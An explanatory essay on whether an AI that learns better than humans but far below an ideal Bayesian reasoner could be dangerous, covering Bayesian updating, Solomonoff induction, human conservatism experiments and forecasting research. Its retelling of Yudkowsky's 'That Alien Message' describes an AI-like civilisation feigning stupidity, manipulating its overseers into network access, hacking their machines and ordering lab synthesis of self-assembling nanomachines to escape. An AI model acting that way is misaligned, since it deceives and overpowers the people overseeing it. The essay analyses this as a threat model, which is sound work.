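# Would an AI that learns better than humans, but far short of an ideal Bayesian reasoner, be dangerous?

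## What an ideal Bayesian reasoner is, and the story behind the question

An ideal Bayesian reasoner is an imaginary learner that considers every hypothesis about the world and correctly updates the probability of each one after every observation. It is named after Thomas Bayes, an 18th-century English clergyman who studied how to infer unknown causes from observed events. People fall short of this ideal because they consider only a handful of explanations, overlook some of the evidence and misjudge the rest. An AI system could learn better than the best humans and still learn far less from its evidence than the ideal reasoner would. Such a system is an intermediate learner, and it is an open question whether one could already threaten people.

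Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, dramatized the question in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). The plot depends on how much a learner can learn from a small amount of data, and probability theory answers part of that exactly.

### Priors, updates and bits of evidence

A Bayesian reasoner starts with a prior, which is the set of probabilities it gives to the hypotheses before it sees the evidence. The probabilities add up to one. Each hypothesis in turn gives a probability to every possible observation. When an observation arrives, the reasoner multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability that this hypothesis gave to the observation, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one again. This is the update, and Bayes' theorem is its formula:

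P(H | data) = P(data | H) × P(H) / P(data)

Here H is a hypothesis, and P(data) is the sum of P(data | H) × P(H) over all the hypotheses.

Suppose a coin is either fair or has heads on both sides, and the reasoner's prior is 20 percent for two-headed and 80 percent for fair. The coin lands heads. That result has probability 1 if the coin is two-headed and one half if it is fair, so the reasoner keeps the 20 and halves the 80 to 40. After rescaling, the probability that the coin is two-headed is 20/60, or one third. A second head raises it to one half, and a third head raises it to two thirds. Each head doubles the odds of two-headed against fair, which go from 1:4 to 2:4, 4:4 and then 8:4. An observation that doubles the odds is one bit of evidence. A single tail would rule out the two-headed hypothesis.

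Someone who had seen many trick coins might start at 50 percent and reach about 89 percent after the same three heads. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) describe it as a central feature of Bayesian thinking that people with different histories can validly hold different probabilities, provided they update consistently, and that shared evidence should eventually bring their probabilities closer together. But Bayes' theorem doesn't specify how to choose the first prior.

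"Bit" also has its everyday computing sense of a binary digit, a 0 or a 1. Yudkowsky writes that a new digit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Before the digit arrives, the hypotheses together give probability p to a 1 and 1 − p to a 0. A 1 eliminates a share 1 − p of the total probability, and a 0 eliminates a share p. (If every hypothesis makes a firm prediction, the eliminated share belongs to the hypotheses that predicted the wrong digit.) The average loss, weighting each case by its probability, is 2p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half, where it equals one half. For the first toss of the coin above, p was 0.6 for heads, so the average loss was 0.48.

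The word "expected" matters because a single digit can eliminate much more probability than the average. A reasoner that is 99 percent sure the next digit will be 0 loses 99 percent of its probability if it sees a 1. But it gives that outcome only a 1 percent chance, so its expected loss per digit is under 2 percent. The expected loss is greatest when the reasoner considers 0 and 1 equally likely. Thirty such digits, each eliminating half of the remaining hypotheses, are enough to pick out one hypothesis from a billion equally probable ones. A learner that eliminated only a quarter of the remaining hypotheses each time would need 73 digits, a comparison adapted from a reader's comment on the story.

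By the same reasoning, a repetitive message carries no more information than its shortest compressed version. A digit also can't change the reasoner's view of a fact if the two are uncorrelated across all the worlds the reasoner considers possible.

### Solomonoff induction

A fully ideal reasoner needs a prior over every possible hypothesis. Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of AI, proposed one in 1964. In his scheme, Solomonoff induction, the history of observations is a string of 0s and 1s, and each hypothesis is a computer program that prints such a string. A program's starting weight halves with each extra binary digit of length, so a program ten digits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight.

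The reasoner then runs all the programs, drops those whose output doesn't match the observations so far, and predicts the next digit by adding up the weights of the remaining programs. According to Rathmanner and Hutter, this design follows both Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the facts and William of Ockham's advice to prefer the simplest. The full version also includes hypotheses that give probabilities instead of firm predictions, and it gives each one the weight 2^(−K), where K is the length of the hypothesis's shortest description.

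Such a mixture is attractive because there is a limit to how much worse it can do than any single predictor in its pool. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short proof. For each digit that comes up, a predictor receives a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that digit, and these penalties are added up. The mixture's total penalty exceeds that of any predictor in the pool by at most the negative logarithm of that predictor's starting weight. If the starting weight was 2^(−100) and the logarithms are to base 2, the mixture falls at most 100 points behind, however long the sequence runs.

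No computer can carry this out. There are infinitely many programs, and some run forever. It may be impossible to tell whether a program that has stopped printing will print more. So a computer can approximate the sum of the weights from below but never finish it, and nobody can know how close an approximation is.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam found a deeper obstacle in 1963, and Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof. Suppose that some computable predictor could learn every sequence that a computer can generate. We can build a sequence by running the predictor at each step and choosing a next digit to which it gives a probability of one half or less. A computer can generate this sequence, since doing so only requires running the predictor and comparing two numbers. But the predictor never learns it, because it never gives the correct next digit a probability above one half. The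 argument applies to every computable predictor, however fast, so more hardware does not help.

A real machine could still imitate the ideal by limiting the length and running time of the programs. Sterkenburg objects that this limited version loses the ability to learn every computable pattern, which made the original attractive. Sterkenburg also objects that the length of a program depends on the programming language, so there are infinitely many Solomonoff reasoners, and two of them can give very different probabilities to the same sequence. Rathmanner and Hutter answer that the choice of language matters little as long as the language is a natural one. They treat the ideal as a gold standard that no human could meet, because meeting it would require perfect logical updating at every instant.

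Nobody can build the ideal reasoner, but that matters little for an argument about danger, which uses the ideal only as an upper limit. The ideal's dependence on language is more of a problem, because anyone who wants to state how far a learner falls below the limit must first specify which language defines it.

### "That Alien Message"

Yudkowsky's story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 on today's scale and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein, instead of one in a million. One night, every second or so, a single star becomes brighter or dimmer by a factor of exactly 256. The timing lines up only when seen from Earth. Almost everyone on the planet starts studying the pattern.

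The digits fall into groups of 32, each made of four groups of eight. After about five hours, at the 16,385th digit, the sequence starts to repeat itself approximately, as the second row of a picture resembles the first. When the signal stops after a month and a half, people have a grid of 256 rows, each with 512 cells of 32 digits, or 4,194,304 binary digits in all. After years of theorising, they have two serious theories. One is that the grid is a flat projection of objects in a five-dimensional space. The other is that it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change step by step under fixed rules. To guard against theories that merely fit the data after the fact, people now and then show only the first 32 rows to brilliant students who have never seen the sequence, and check how well the students' models predict the other 224.

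A second grid arrives ten years later. Within its first 128 digits, the physicists can see that the five-dimensional theory explains it as the same objects after small movements, and that the leading automaton theories cannot explain it. The third grid, after another ten years, contains information about acceleration, and the physicists have to revise their physics substantially. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

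Here Yudkowsky interrupts the story to argue that even Einstein came nowhere near using his evidence efficiently, and that a superintelligence would think of general relativity after seeing a few frames of a falling apple. When the story resumes, millennia have passed, and the frames show creatures with tentacles trying to teach humanity the word "rock". The senders are evidently rather dull, and their Einsteins may be on the level of human undergraduates. Humanity also becomes fairly certain that its universe is a simulation on one of the senders' computers. It decides not to probe the simulation for bugs, because it might accidentally shut itself down. It decides to get out, and to act stupid until it does.

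When the aliens explain how to signal back, the humans take thirty alien minutes to study their psychology and talk them into a connection to their internet. The humans work out the network's protocols in five more minutes, then break into other machines, read the aliens' physics papers and learn more from the experiments than the aliens had. They solve the aliens' equivalent of protein folding, send disguised orders to laboratories, and pay an alien to mix some vials that came in the mail. The mixture assembles itself into tiny machines that the humans control. All this takes three alien days from the first conversation, and the aliens never suspect anything. Those three days are half a billion years for the humans, so they have an enormous advantage in thinking speed as well as their skill with evidence.

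In the comments under the story, a reader asked whether the people of Earth were collectively the AI, and the answer was yes. The humans stand for the AI and the aliens for present-day people. That makes three levels of learner: the aliens at the bottom, the humans well above them, and Solomonoff induction at the top. Solomonoff induction appears only in Yudkowsky's commentary, where he writes that nothing he showed the humans doing "even begins to approach" its limits. He would also bet, though not at very extreme odds, that no superintelligence will ever come close to using its evidence efficiently. So by his own account, the humans defeat the aliens despite being far from ideal learners.

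It wins because Yudkowsky wrote it that way, and a plot is no evidence about what a real system could do. The decoding half can at least be checked for plausibility, and one commenter objected that humans are clever enough to analyse the signals only because they grew up with far richer data. This is a fair point, because the humans in the story start with the whole of mathematics and physics as well as the four million digits. In Bayesian terms, their prior already holds a great deal of earlier learning. Yudkowsky replied, in effect, that mathematicians would have invented vector spaces and projections even in a world where nobody had ever seen a solid object projected onto a flat surface, and he may be right.

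### The claim in "AGI Ruin"

Fourteen years later, Yudkowsky made the point without fiction in *AGI Ruin* (2022). It lists 43 reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, to be lethal. The first item in the edition that MIRI hosts is that AGI "will not be upper-bounded by human ability or human learning speed". Yudkowsky argues that a system much smarter than people could learn from less evidence than they need. He grants that theoretical upper bounds exist, but says that they seem very high and that nothing guarantees events will move slowly enough for people to react.

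He cites the limit of one half per digit as support, but he leaves out the word "expected", without which the statement is false for any surprising digit. He also cites AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of the board game Go after playing against itself for about a day. AlphaZero is good evidence that skill need not level off at the level of human teachers, but poor evidence about learning from less data, because it played millions of games, far more than any human could play in a lifetime.

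Whether the story is relevant to real AI depends on how much better than humans a system could learn, whether a small part of that improvement would be enough to make it dangerous, and how fast an AI system could improve that much. Yudkowsky mostly asserts his answers to these questions without arguing for them.

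## What it means to be halfway between human and ideal

"Smarter" can mean at least four different things, although the phrase "smarter than people but far from ideal" suggests a single line with people near one end and the ideal Bayesian reasoner at the other. Suppose two trainee doctors are learning to recognise a rare disease. If one needs to see fewer patients than the other before she can diagnose it reliably, she has higher learning efficiency. If she needs a minute of reasoning per patient where her colleague needs an hour, she has higher thinking speed. If she read more about the disease before she met her first patient, she has more stored knowledge. If her diagnoses today are more often correct, she has more final skill.

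Final skill depends on the other three and on how much evidence the learner has had, so it is a poor guide to any one of them. AlphaZero became highly skilled at Go but learned inefficiently, playing millions of games to get there. The humans in Yudkowsky's story both learn more efficiently and think faster than the aliens, so readers can't tell which advantage defeats the aliens.

The same distinctions explain how a system can be better than people and still "sub-superintelligent". A superintelligence greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field of thought. A system that beats the best humans by a small margin in every field doesn't meet that definition, nor does one that beats them by a wide margin only in biology and programming. A system could also learn better than any person and still know very little because it has only just started. That system might not stay sub-superintelligent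 for long, since enough data could make it superintelligent without any improvement in how it learns.

### Where halfway would be

Suppose there are a billion equally probable hypotheses, one of them true, and each observation lets a learner remove a fraction f of the ones that remain. After n observations, 10^9 × (1 − f)^n hypotheses are left. The learner is down to one when

n = ln(10^9) / −ln(1 − f)

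This gives the earlier figures of about 30 observations for a half and 73 for a quarter. A learner that removes only 1 percent needs 2,062. Let the learner that removes half stand for the ideal reasoner, since nobody can expect to remove more with a yes-or-no observation, and let the one that removes 1 percent stand for a person. (The 1 percent is purely for illustration.) A learner halfway between them could be any of these:

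| Quantity to average | Share of hypotheses the halfway learner removes each time | Observations it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Bits of evidence per observation | 29.6% | about 59 |
| Fraction f | 25.5% | about 70 |
| Logarithm of the number of observations | 8.0% | about 249 |
| Number of observations | 2.0% | about 1,046 |

Every row is calculated correctly, but the last learner needs almost 18 times as many observations as the first. The learner that needs 1,046 has only halved the person's requirement, while the one that needs 70 has cut it by a factor of 29 and is close to the ideal. An argument that a "halfway" system would be dangerous could be plausible for one and weak for the other.

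The logarithmic scale is probably the most natural, because people usually compare data needs as ratios. On this scale, the halfway learner needs 249 observations, about an eighth as many as the person and about eight times as many as the ideal. But the halfway point depends heavily on how much the person learns from each observation. If the person removed 0.1 percent of the hypotheses each time instead of 1 percent, it would move to about 790 observations. With averaging f, the same change would move it only from 70 to 72.

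"Halfway" has no meaning until someone states the quantity and both endpoints. The same is true of Yudkowsky's diagram, which puts a village idiot and Einstein almost side by side on a long line of intelligence. Comparing two learners on a particular task is usually clearer than using the word "halfway". For example, a system might need a tenth of the observations that the best people need to reach the same accuracy.

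Even that comparison can mislead if we mix up the four kinds of "smarter". Stored knowledge can make a mediocre learner look like an excellent one. Suppose a learner rules out a quarter of the remaining hypotheses with each observation, but already knows enough to start with a thousand hypotheses instead of a billion. It finishes after about 24 observations, sooner than an ideal reasoner that starts with a billion.

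Thinking speed has a more complicated effect. Suppose the ideal reasoner needs 30 observations and thinks about each for a day, while the worse learner, also starting with the full billion, needs 73 and thinks about each for an hour. If all the data is already available, the worse learner finishes in about three days and the ideal reasoner takes a month. If each observation comes from a day-long experiment, the worse learner spends most of its time waiting and finishes more than a month after the ideal reasoner.

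### How people compare with Bayes' theorem

Psychologists can measure how far people fall short of the ideal when a task is simple enough to have a known Bayesian answer. The classic task uses two bags of poker chips. One holds 700 red chips and 300 blue, and the other holds the reverse. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. The experimenter then asks people how likely it is that the chips came from the mostly red bag.

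Each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by 7/3, so four of the reds cancel the four blues and four reds remain. The odds are (7/3)^4, or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of 97 percent. Most people answer about 70 percent, which would be correct after a single red chip, even though they have four chips' worth of evidence.

The psychologist Ward Edwards called this tendency conservatism. In *Conservatism in human information processing* (1968), he estimated that it takes two to five observations to change people's opinions as much as one observation should. He thought the main cause was that people understand each piece of evidence correctly but combine the pieces badly. *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) reported three experiments in which the size of the bias did not depend on the prior probabilities or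 the amount of data. The bias shrank as each piece of data became less informative, so it may disappear or reverse when the evidence is weak enough.

It does reverse, according to *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024). The researchers showed 500 online participants one card from one of two decks. For example, if the green deck had 202 spades and 135 diamonds and the purple deck had the reverse, a spade meant a 60 percent chance that the deck was green. Participants estimated the probability themselves, and accurate answers gave them a chance of a larger bonus. Over 12 rounds, the researchers varied the mix of suits so that the correct answer ranged from just above 50 percent to about 95 percent.

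Almost all participants moved in the right direction, but their answers varied too little with the strength of the evidence. They treated very weak evidence as more than twice as strong as it was, and very strong evidence as about two-thirds as strong. They switched from overreacting to underreacting where the correct answer was about 64 percent. On average, they treated a card of true strength S as if its strength were 0.88 × S^0.76, where S is the natural logarithm of the odds the card justifies. By this formula, people say about 88 percent when a card justifies an answer of 95 percent, and about 51.1 percent when it justifies 50.5 percent.

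Earlier experiments missed the overreaction because they rarely used evidence this weak. The results also show that poor combination of evidence can't fully explain conservatism, since conservatism also occurred with a single card, when there was nothing to combine. But poor combination seems to be part of the explanation, because people reacted less to several cards than to one card of the same total strength.

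Augenblick and colleagues suggest that people usually know which way a piece of news points but have only a rough idea of how strong it is. A sensible person adjusts a rough estimate towards a typical value, which makes weak news look stronger and strong news look weaker. In their model, a Bayesian with only a noisy estimate of the evidence's strength would do the same. Consistent with this, the effect was smaller in people with more practice at the task and in people who scored higher on a short test of careful reasoning. A second experiment with 500 people found the same pattern when the prior probability of the green deck was one half, one third or one quarter.

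A card game with 337 cards is a bit like a maths exam, so the researchers also asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning at different points in an imaginary game. A basket that gives a team the lead is weak evidence that it will win if scored in the first quarter, and strong evidence if scored in the fourth. Compared with an outside statistical estimate, the fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter and underreacted in the fourth, with the shift coming in the third.

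Real markets are harder to test, because nobody knows the correct probability. But researchers can still check a property that every Bayesian's probabilities have. The movement of a probability p is the sum of its squared changes, and its uncertainty is p(1 − p). On average, a Bayesian's movement must equal the fall in uncertainty. Take the coin that has a 20 percent chance of being two-headed and is otherwise fair. Heads has a probability of 0.6 and raises the 20 percent to a third, which is a movement of 0.018 and a rise in uncertainty of 0.062. Tails has a probability of 0.4 and lowers it to zero, which is a movement of 0.04 and a fall in uncertainty of 0.16. Averaged over the two outcomes, the movement and the fall in uncertainty are both 0.027. If movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty on average, people are overreacting.

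Augenblick and colleagues applied this test to more than 5 million bets on about 260,000 sporting events, and to about 20 years of option prices on the S&P 500, an index of American shares. The probabilities implied by these prices moved too much when the outcome was a long way off. They moved too little near the end of sporting events, and no more than they should in the last two weeks before an option expired. This agrees with the experiments, but the researchers had to use the time left as a stand-in for the strength of the news, and prices also reflect how much risk traders will accept.

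The direction of the error also depends on the question people have to answer. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2024) gave participants the same information for two tasks. Participants underreacted when inferring the hidden state that had produced a signal, and overreacted when revising a forecast.

Human learning therefore can't be placed at a single point below the ideal. Someone who overreacts to weak evidence changes their beliefs too much and ends up less accurate, so they haven't learned more from it than a Bayesian would. Being closer to the ideal means having more accurate probabilities, which often requires changing one's mind less.

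The errors in these experiments are also fairly small. If people need two to five observations to change their minds as much as one observation should, a perfect learner could learn as much as they do from between a half and a fifth of the data, which doesn't sound dangerous. A pocket calculator would remove most of the card players' error, because they had every number they needed and only had to do the calculation.

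### When the learner has to invent the hypotheses

That estimate is less reassuring because science isn't like drawing cards. In the card game, the experimenter states that there are exactly two possible decks and how many cards of each suit they contain, so the participants never have to think of a third deck. A scientist usually begins with data that no existing theory explains well, and has to come up with a theory as well as judge it. Bayes' theorem describes how to redistribute probability among existing hypotheses, but not how to come up with new ones.

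A commenter on *Against strong bayesianism* (2020), an essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, illustrated this with points that lie along a parabola. Someone who considers only straight lines can find the best line and keep updating correctly forever as more points come in, without ever thinking of a parabola. Someone who considers all polynomials will find the parabola quickly. But a broader question, such as which thought best explains the points, is too vague for anyone to turn into a list of hypotheses.

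The ideal reasoner avoids this problem because its list includes every hypothesis from the start. The worked example assumes, without saying so, that a real learner's list of a billion hypotheses includes the true one. If it doesn't, a learner that removes half the list with each observation reaches a wrong answer in 30 steps.

So the experiments measure the part of learning in which people get the most help. The card games provide no evidence about how much better than people something could be at inventing hypotheses. People might be close to the limit of this ability or very far from it. An AI system could also have the opposite strengths and weaknesses from a human scientist, updating almost perfectly but coming up with poor hypotheses.

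### A comparison that needs no ideal

Writers on AI safety also use a standard that compares two learners directly, without reference to the ideal. A learner is epistemically efficient relative to you in some field if you can't predict which way its mistakes will go.

A weather service that gives a 30 percent chance of rain tomorrow is efficient relative to you if you can't tell whether 30 percent is too high or too low. Your best estimate is then also 30 percent, even though the service may well be wrong. If you have noticed that it rains on half of the days to which the service gives 30 percent, you can correct the forecast, so the service is not efficient relative to you. A meteorologist might find errors that you can't, so the same service can be efficient relative to you but not to her.

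This standard suits an intermediate learner because a system can be efficient relative to every human being and still be far from the ideal reasoner. People who oppose such a system can't base a plan on mistakes they can't foresee. But a system either is epistemically efficient or isn't, so the standard doesn't measure how much better one learner is than another. It also concerns the quality of a learner's estimates and ignores how much data went into them, so a system that learns little from each example could still meet it with enough experience.

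In some fields, an AI system can use a routine method to become efficient relative to people, meaning that people can't predict the direction of its errors. Suppose a system predicts the results of medical tests from patients' symptoms. It could collect thousands of old cases with known results, calculate its average error for each type of patient, and subtract that error from its future predictions. This works only if the old cases exist and are cheap to obtain, and if people can't spot a type of patient that the system doesn't separate from the others. We should therefore expect the first systems that are efficient relative to people to be so in some fields and not in others.

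### Whether the ideal is on the same scale

Ngo rejects the idea of a scale with the ideal reasoner at the top. He argues against strong Bayesianism, the view that the ideal Bayesian reasoner defines rationality and should shape how we think about less capable reasoners. He does not object to Bayesian statistics as a practical tool.

Ngo starts with Blockhead, an imaginary AI from the philosopher Ned Block that consists only of a gigantic table of inputs and responses. Suppose the table contains the best possible action for every series of inputs that could arrive in the next million years. Blockhead would behave exactly like an ideal superintelligence for that time just by looking up entries. Ngo thinks that studying it would teach us very little about intelligent machines, because looking up entries is not a perfected form of thinking. He says the same of the Solomonoff reasoner. To use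 a piece of evidence, it has to work out how every possible universe would have developed up to that moment, which human scientists don't do even on a small scale.

If he is right, becoming more like the ideal may not make a real reasoner better. Ngo develops this point in a dialogue where Alice tries to imitate the ideal reasoner and Bob, a Bayesian, keeps telling her to stop. The ideal reasoner never has to reconsider old evidence, so Alice proposes to ignore hers. It considers every hypothesis, so she wants to spend time on the possibility that a demon is deceiving her. It gains nothing from testing its theories on future events, so she would skip the tests. Each change makes her more like the ideal in one respect but worse at reasoning. In the end Bob can offer only advice such as using base rates and changing your mind when the evidence changes, which Alice points out is not specifically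 Bayesian.

One commenter answered that much of Bob's advice follows from the Bayesian position, although the dialogue presents it almost as a series of concessions. Bayesians can explain why a limited reasoner that wants the most accurate beliefs should limit its effort. This seems right about Alice's mistakes, because she copies the ideal reasoner's procedure when she should aim for the accuracy of its answers.

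A machine's danger also depends on its accuracy, whether or not it thinks. A Blockhead that contained a perfect plan for seizing power would be as dangerous as a thinking machine with the same plan. But no one could ever build Blockhead, so this doesn't settle whether we can learn anything from the ideal about machines that people could build.

Another commenter sarcastically pointed out that science is full of useful limits that no real thing reaches. Physicists treat a gas as if it had infinitely many particles, and computer scientists judge a program by how its running time grows as its input becomes very large. Ngo replied that he knew of no general rule for which idealisations are useful. Where nobody has a well-tested model, as with intelligence, he thinks it is easy to overrate the best available mathematics, because proofs look like concrete progress. Someone also commented that some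 limits do mislead, since the matrix multiplication methods that are fastest for infinitely large inputs are impractical for real ones.

The best reply compares the ideal reasoner to the Carnot engine, an imaginary engine that turns as much heat into work as the laws of physics allow. The commenter who proposed the comparison says that nobody improves a car by writing thermodynamic equations on the engine casing. A good engine designer still knows about the Carnot limit, because it applies to every heat engine, including those that work very differently from the Carnot engine. The ideal reasoner could likewise set a limit for learners that don't resemble it.

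This reply justifies treating the ideal as a limit, but not as the end of a measuring scale. Anyone can calculate the Carnot limit from two temperatures. An engine that runs between 600 and 300 kelvin can turn at most half of its heat into work, so one that turns a quarter into work is halfway to the limit. We can calculate a similar number for an ideal reasoner in the case of two decks of cards, where the hypotheses and their probabilities are known. But no one can calculate what the ideal reasoner would conclude if it had to work out physics from watching an apple fall, and the answer would depend on the programming language that defines the prior.

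## How much more could be learned from the same evidence

In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky made the bold guess that a Bayesian superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. It might still prefer Newton's theory, but it would be considering Einstein's directly. If it could also see a bent blade of grass, it might need only one frame. If this is right, people leave nearly all the information in their evidence unused, and a learner could draw far more from it than they do and still be far from ideal.

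### Three frames of a falling apple

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, thinks the passage is wrong or at least misleading. He accepts that a learner would get a lot of information from the first frames. If the apple turns a little between two frames, marks at the centre of its image move further than marks near the edge, and some disappear on one side while new ones appear on the other. A clever learner could infer from this that the red patch is a solid three-dimensional object. A third frame could show that the apple is speeding up.

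After that, the frames become increasingly redundant. Once the learner is confident that the apple accelerates at a constant rate, it can predict the 21st frame from the first 20, so it learns almost nothing from seeing it, even if each picture holds millions of binary digits.

The frames also fit too many theories to single out Newton's. The camera might be aboard a spaceship accelerating at a constant rate. The ground might pull on everything equally, or only on things with some unseen property like electric charge. Newton's theory explains the fall by a mass outside the picture that is about 10^25 times heavier than anything in it. If two apples fall side by side, they don't visibly move towards each other, which seems to count against a theory in which all masses attract.

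titotal calculates how weak that attraction is, but he makes a slip. Two apples of 0.1 kg each, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r² = 6.67 × 10^−11 × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10^−12 newtons

He gives about 2 × 10^−12 for the force, which is close enough, but he uses the same number for the acceleration without dividing by the apple's mass. The correct acceleration is 2.7 × 10^−11 m/s², roughly ten times his value. Each apple would move 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds, not the tenth of a nanometre he gives. Alone in empty space, the apples would collide after about 30 hours, not five days.

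His conclusion still holds by a wide margin. If a webcam picture is a metre wide and 2,000 pixels across, one pixel covers half a millimetre, which is almost 400,000 times as far as each apple moves. Averaging over many clips reduces random error only with the square root of their number, so it would take about 140 billion ten-second clips to reduce an error of one pixel to the size of that movement. Those clips would also have to keep the apples in view, whereas an apple falling for ten seconds would drop nearly 500 metres and leave the picture almost at once. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, more than seven billion times the attraction between the apples. Two neighbouring apples might also change the airflow so that the air pushes them together, and averaging would not remove that effect. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two balls in the 18th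 century, he needed a 160 kg ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

General relativity is even further out of reach, because a video of an apple shows neither of two classic observations that support it. Mercury's orbit turns about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and the Sun bends passing starlight by about one two-thousandth of a degree.

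### Having a hypothesis and having grounds to believe it

titotal's reply is directed at the claim that the frames would give a superintelligence good reason to believe these theories. He admits that Yudkowsky may have meant only that it would write down the equations, as mathematicians write down geometries that nobody needs. For an ideal reasoner this weaker claim is trivial, because every hypothesis is already on its list.

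Suppose general relativity and the simple rule "everything speeds up downwards at the same rate" give equal probability to every frame of a video of falling apples. By Bayes' theorem, the video then doesn't change the odds between them. If the shortest program for general relativity is 100 binary digits longer than the program for the simple rule, Solomonoff induction starts general relativity at odds of about 1 to 10^30 against the simple rule, and a thousand hours of video would not change those odds. The ideal reasoner would have Einstein's theory on its list of hypotheses but give it almost no probability.

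Coming up with general relativity at all would be an achievement for a real learner, but it is conceivable. Einstein started from the thought that someone in a closed cabin can't tell whether the cabin is standing on Earth or accelerating through space, a situation much like titotal's spaceship. A very inventive learner might follow the same path after noticing that everything falls at the same rate. It would still have no reason to believe the result, but it would know what to measure. Arthur Eddington and his colleagues photographed the stars around the Sun during the 1919 eclipse because Einstein had predicted how far their images would shift. A learner that is good at inventing hypotheses can therefore save a lot of time, if someone can make the measurement.

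titotal also played a trick on his readers. He showed them a picture of an apple and one of some grass, asked how a superintelligence could get from these to general relativity, and revealed at the end that both were computer graphics. Neither program contained Newton's gravity or Einstein's. A learner has to allow for such possibilities too, and they make it harder to be confident in any deep theory on the basis of a few pictures.

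### What the data contain, what a machine can compute, and what needs an experiment

A learner can have enough evidence to determine an answer but too little computing power to find it. Suppose you intercept a page of English encrypted with a key of 128 random binary digits. Almost certainly, only one key turns the page into readable English, so the page contains enough information to determine the original message. An ideal reasoner would read it immediately, but a computer that tested a billion billion keys per second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all.

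Now suppose the sender used a random key as long as the message and never reused it. For every English text of that length, there is a key that produces it, so the page contains no information about which text is the right one. The ideal reasoner can't read it any better than you can. Someone would have to go and find the key, which is like doing an experiment.

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a post by a pseudonymous computer scientist, applies the same distinction to the apple. If someone has three siblings, and you know only that the first is male and the second female, no intelligence can work out the sex of the third. The writer thinks the apple frames also contain too little information to discover gravity, and doubts that any system could extract it even if they contained enough. For example, a map contains the shortest route through 200 cities, but there are about 10^372 routes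 to compare.

That example overstates the difficulty. Finding the exact answer for a couple of hundred cities would take longer than the lifespan of the universe, as the post claims, only if someone tried every route. Mathematicians have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of points by ruling out huge groups of routes without checking each one. The computing needed depends heavily on the method, and a better learner might find a better method.

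The post's central argument is that any inference takes a series of steps. Getting from knowing nothing to knowing about gravity takes some minimum number of steps, and a system that seems to skip some of them must have known something already. Intelligent systems save steps by storing earlier results, as a child who has memorised the multiplication table no longer has to add sevens together. The writer argues that even if a designer built in the right assumptions from the start, those assumptions would also be knowledge that had to come from somewhere.

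This argument is convincing against a mind that knows nothing and sees three frames. It matters less for real AI systems, because their training data includes physics textbooks. The post also gives no estimate of the smallest number of steps and says the number may be quite small, so it doesn't show that people are anywhere near the minimum.

An ideal reasoner has unlimited computing power by definition, so it stops learning from data only when there is nothing left to learn. An intermediate learner, like people, will usually run out of computing power or good ideas before then. It could later learn more from the same data with faster hardware or a better method. It will also ask for new experiments sooner than the ideal reasoner would, and need more of them. Neither learner can make a clinical trial finish early. titotal thinks an AI could have worked out the laws of physics from the same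 experiments far faster than people did, but would still have needed those experiments. A better learner should therefore gain most where people already have plenty of data they haven't understood, and least where they spend their time waiting for results.

### Where human experts fall short

Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, reviews research on human expertise to estimate how far AI could surpass it. He points out that a limit on prediction doesn't imply that people are close to it, so the limit doesn't show that there is little room for improvement. He accepts that the limit exists, because small errors in a forecast grow over time and looking further ahead can require exponentially more measurements and computing, as it does with the weather.

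People become experts only in fields that have stable links between what they can observe and what happens next, and that give them quick, clear feedback on their judgements. Weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges have both and perform well. Sotala, citing the psychologist James Shanteau, lists court judges, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts among the poor performers. An intelligence analyst faces a different problem every time and may never learn whether the answer was right.

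Even people who get good feedback fall short of what is possible, since chess programs now easily beat every chess master. A field that people predict poorly may still be predictable. In the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting contest, volunteers predicted events such as missile tests and elections and received scores for their accuracy. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent earns 0.25. After a year, the best participants, called superforecasters, scored 0.125, while the others scored 0.185. (Sotala's figures are twice as large because he uses a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2.) A newspaper reported that the superforecasters also beat professional analysts with access to secret data, but that claim comes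 from a single unnamed participant.

Superforecasters predicted events 300 days away more accurately than other forecasters predicted events 100 days away. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) cites a study that found a wider gap, 300 days versus 60. At least some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on their many predictions, so Sotala thinks they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than everyone else. If so, considering modestly more factors can make a forecaster much more accurate. People can usually keep only about three causes in mind when they imagine how a situation will develop, while a computer model can hold thousands.

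The contest shows that most people, though not necessarily superforecasters, are well below the limit for events up to a year or so ahead. For events three to five years away, accuracy falls towards chance, and nobody knows how much of the lost accuracy a better learner could recover.

### Whether people are near the ceiling in persuasion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the best people have almost no room left to improve at some important tasks. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that forecasting and persuasion involve a lot of irreducible error, which comes from chance and which no skill can remove. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting geopolitical events, especially if the human forecasters work in teams and use simple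 software.

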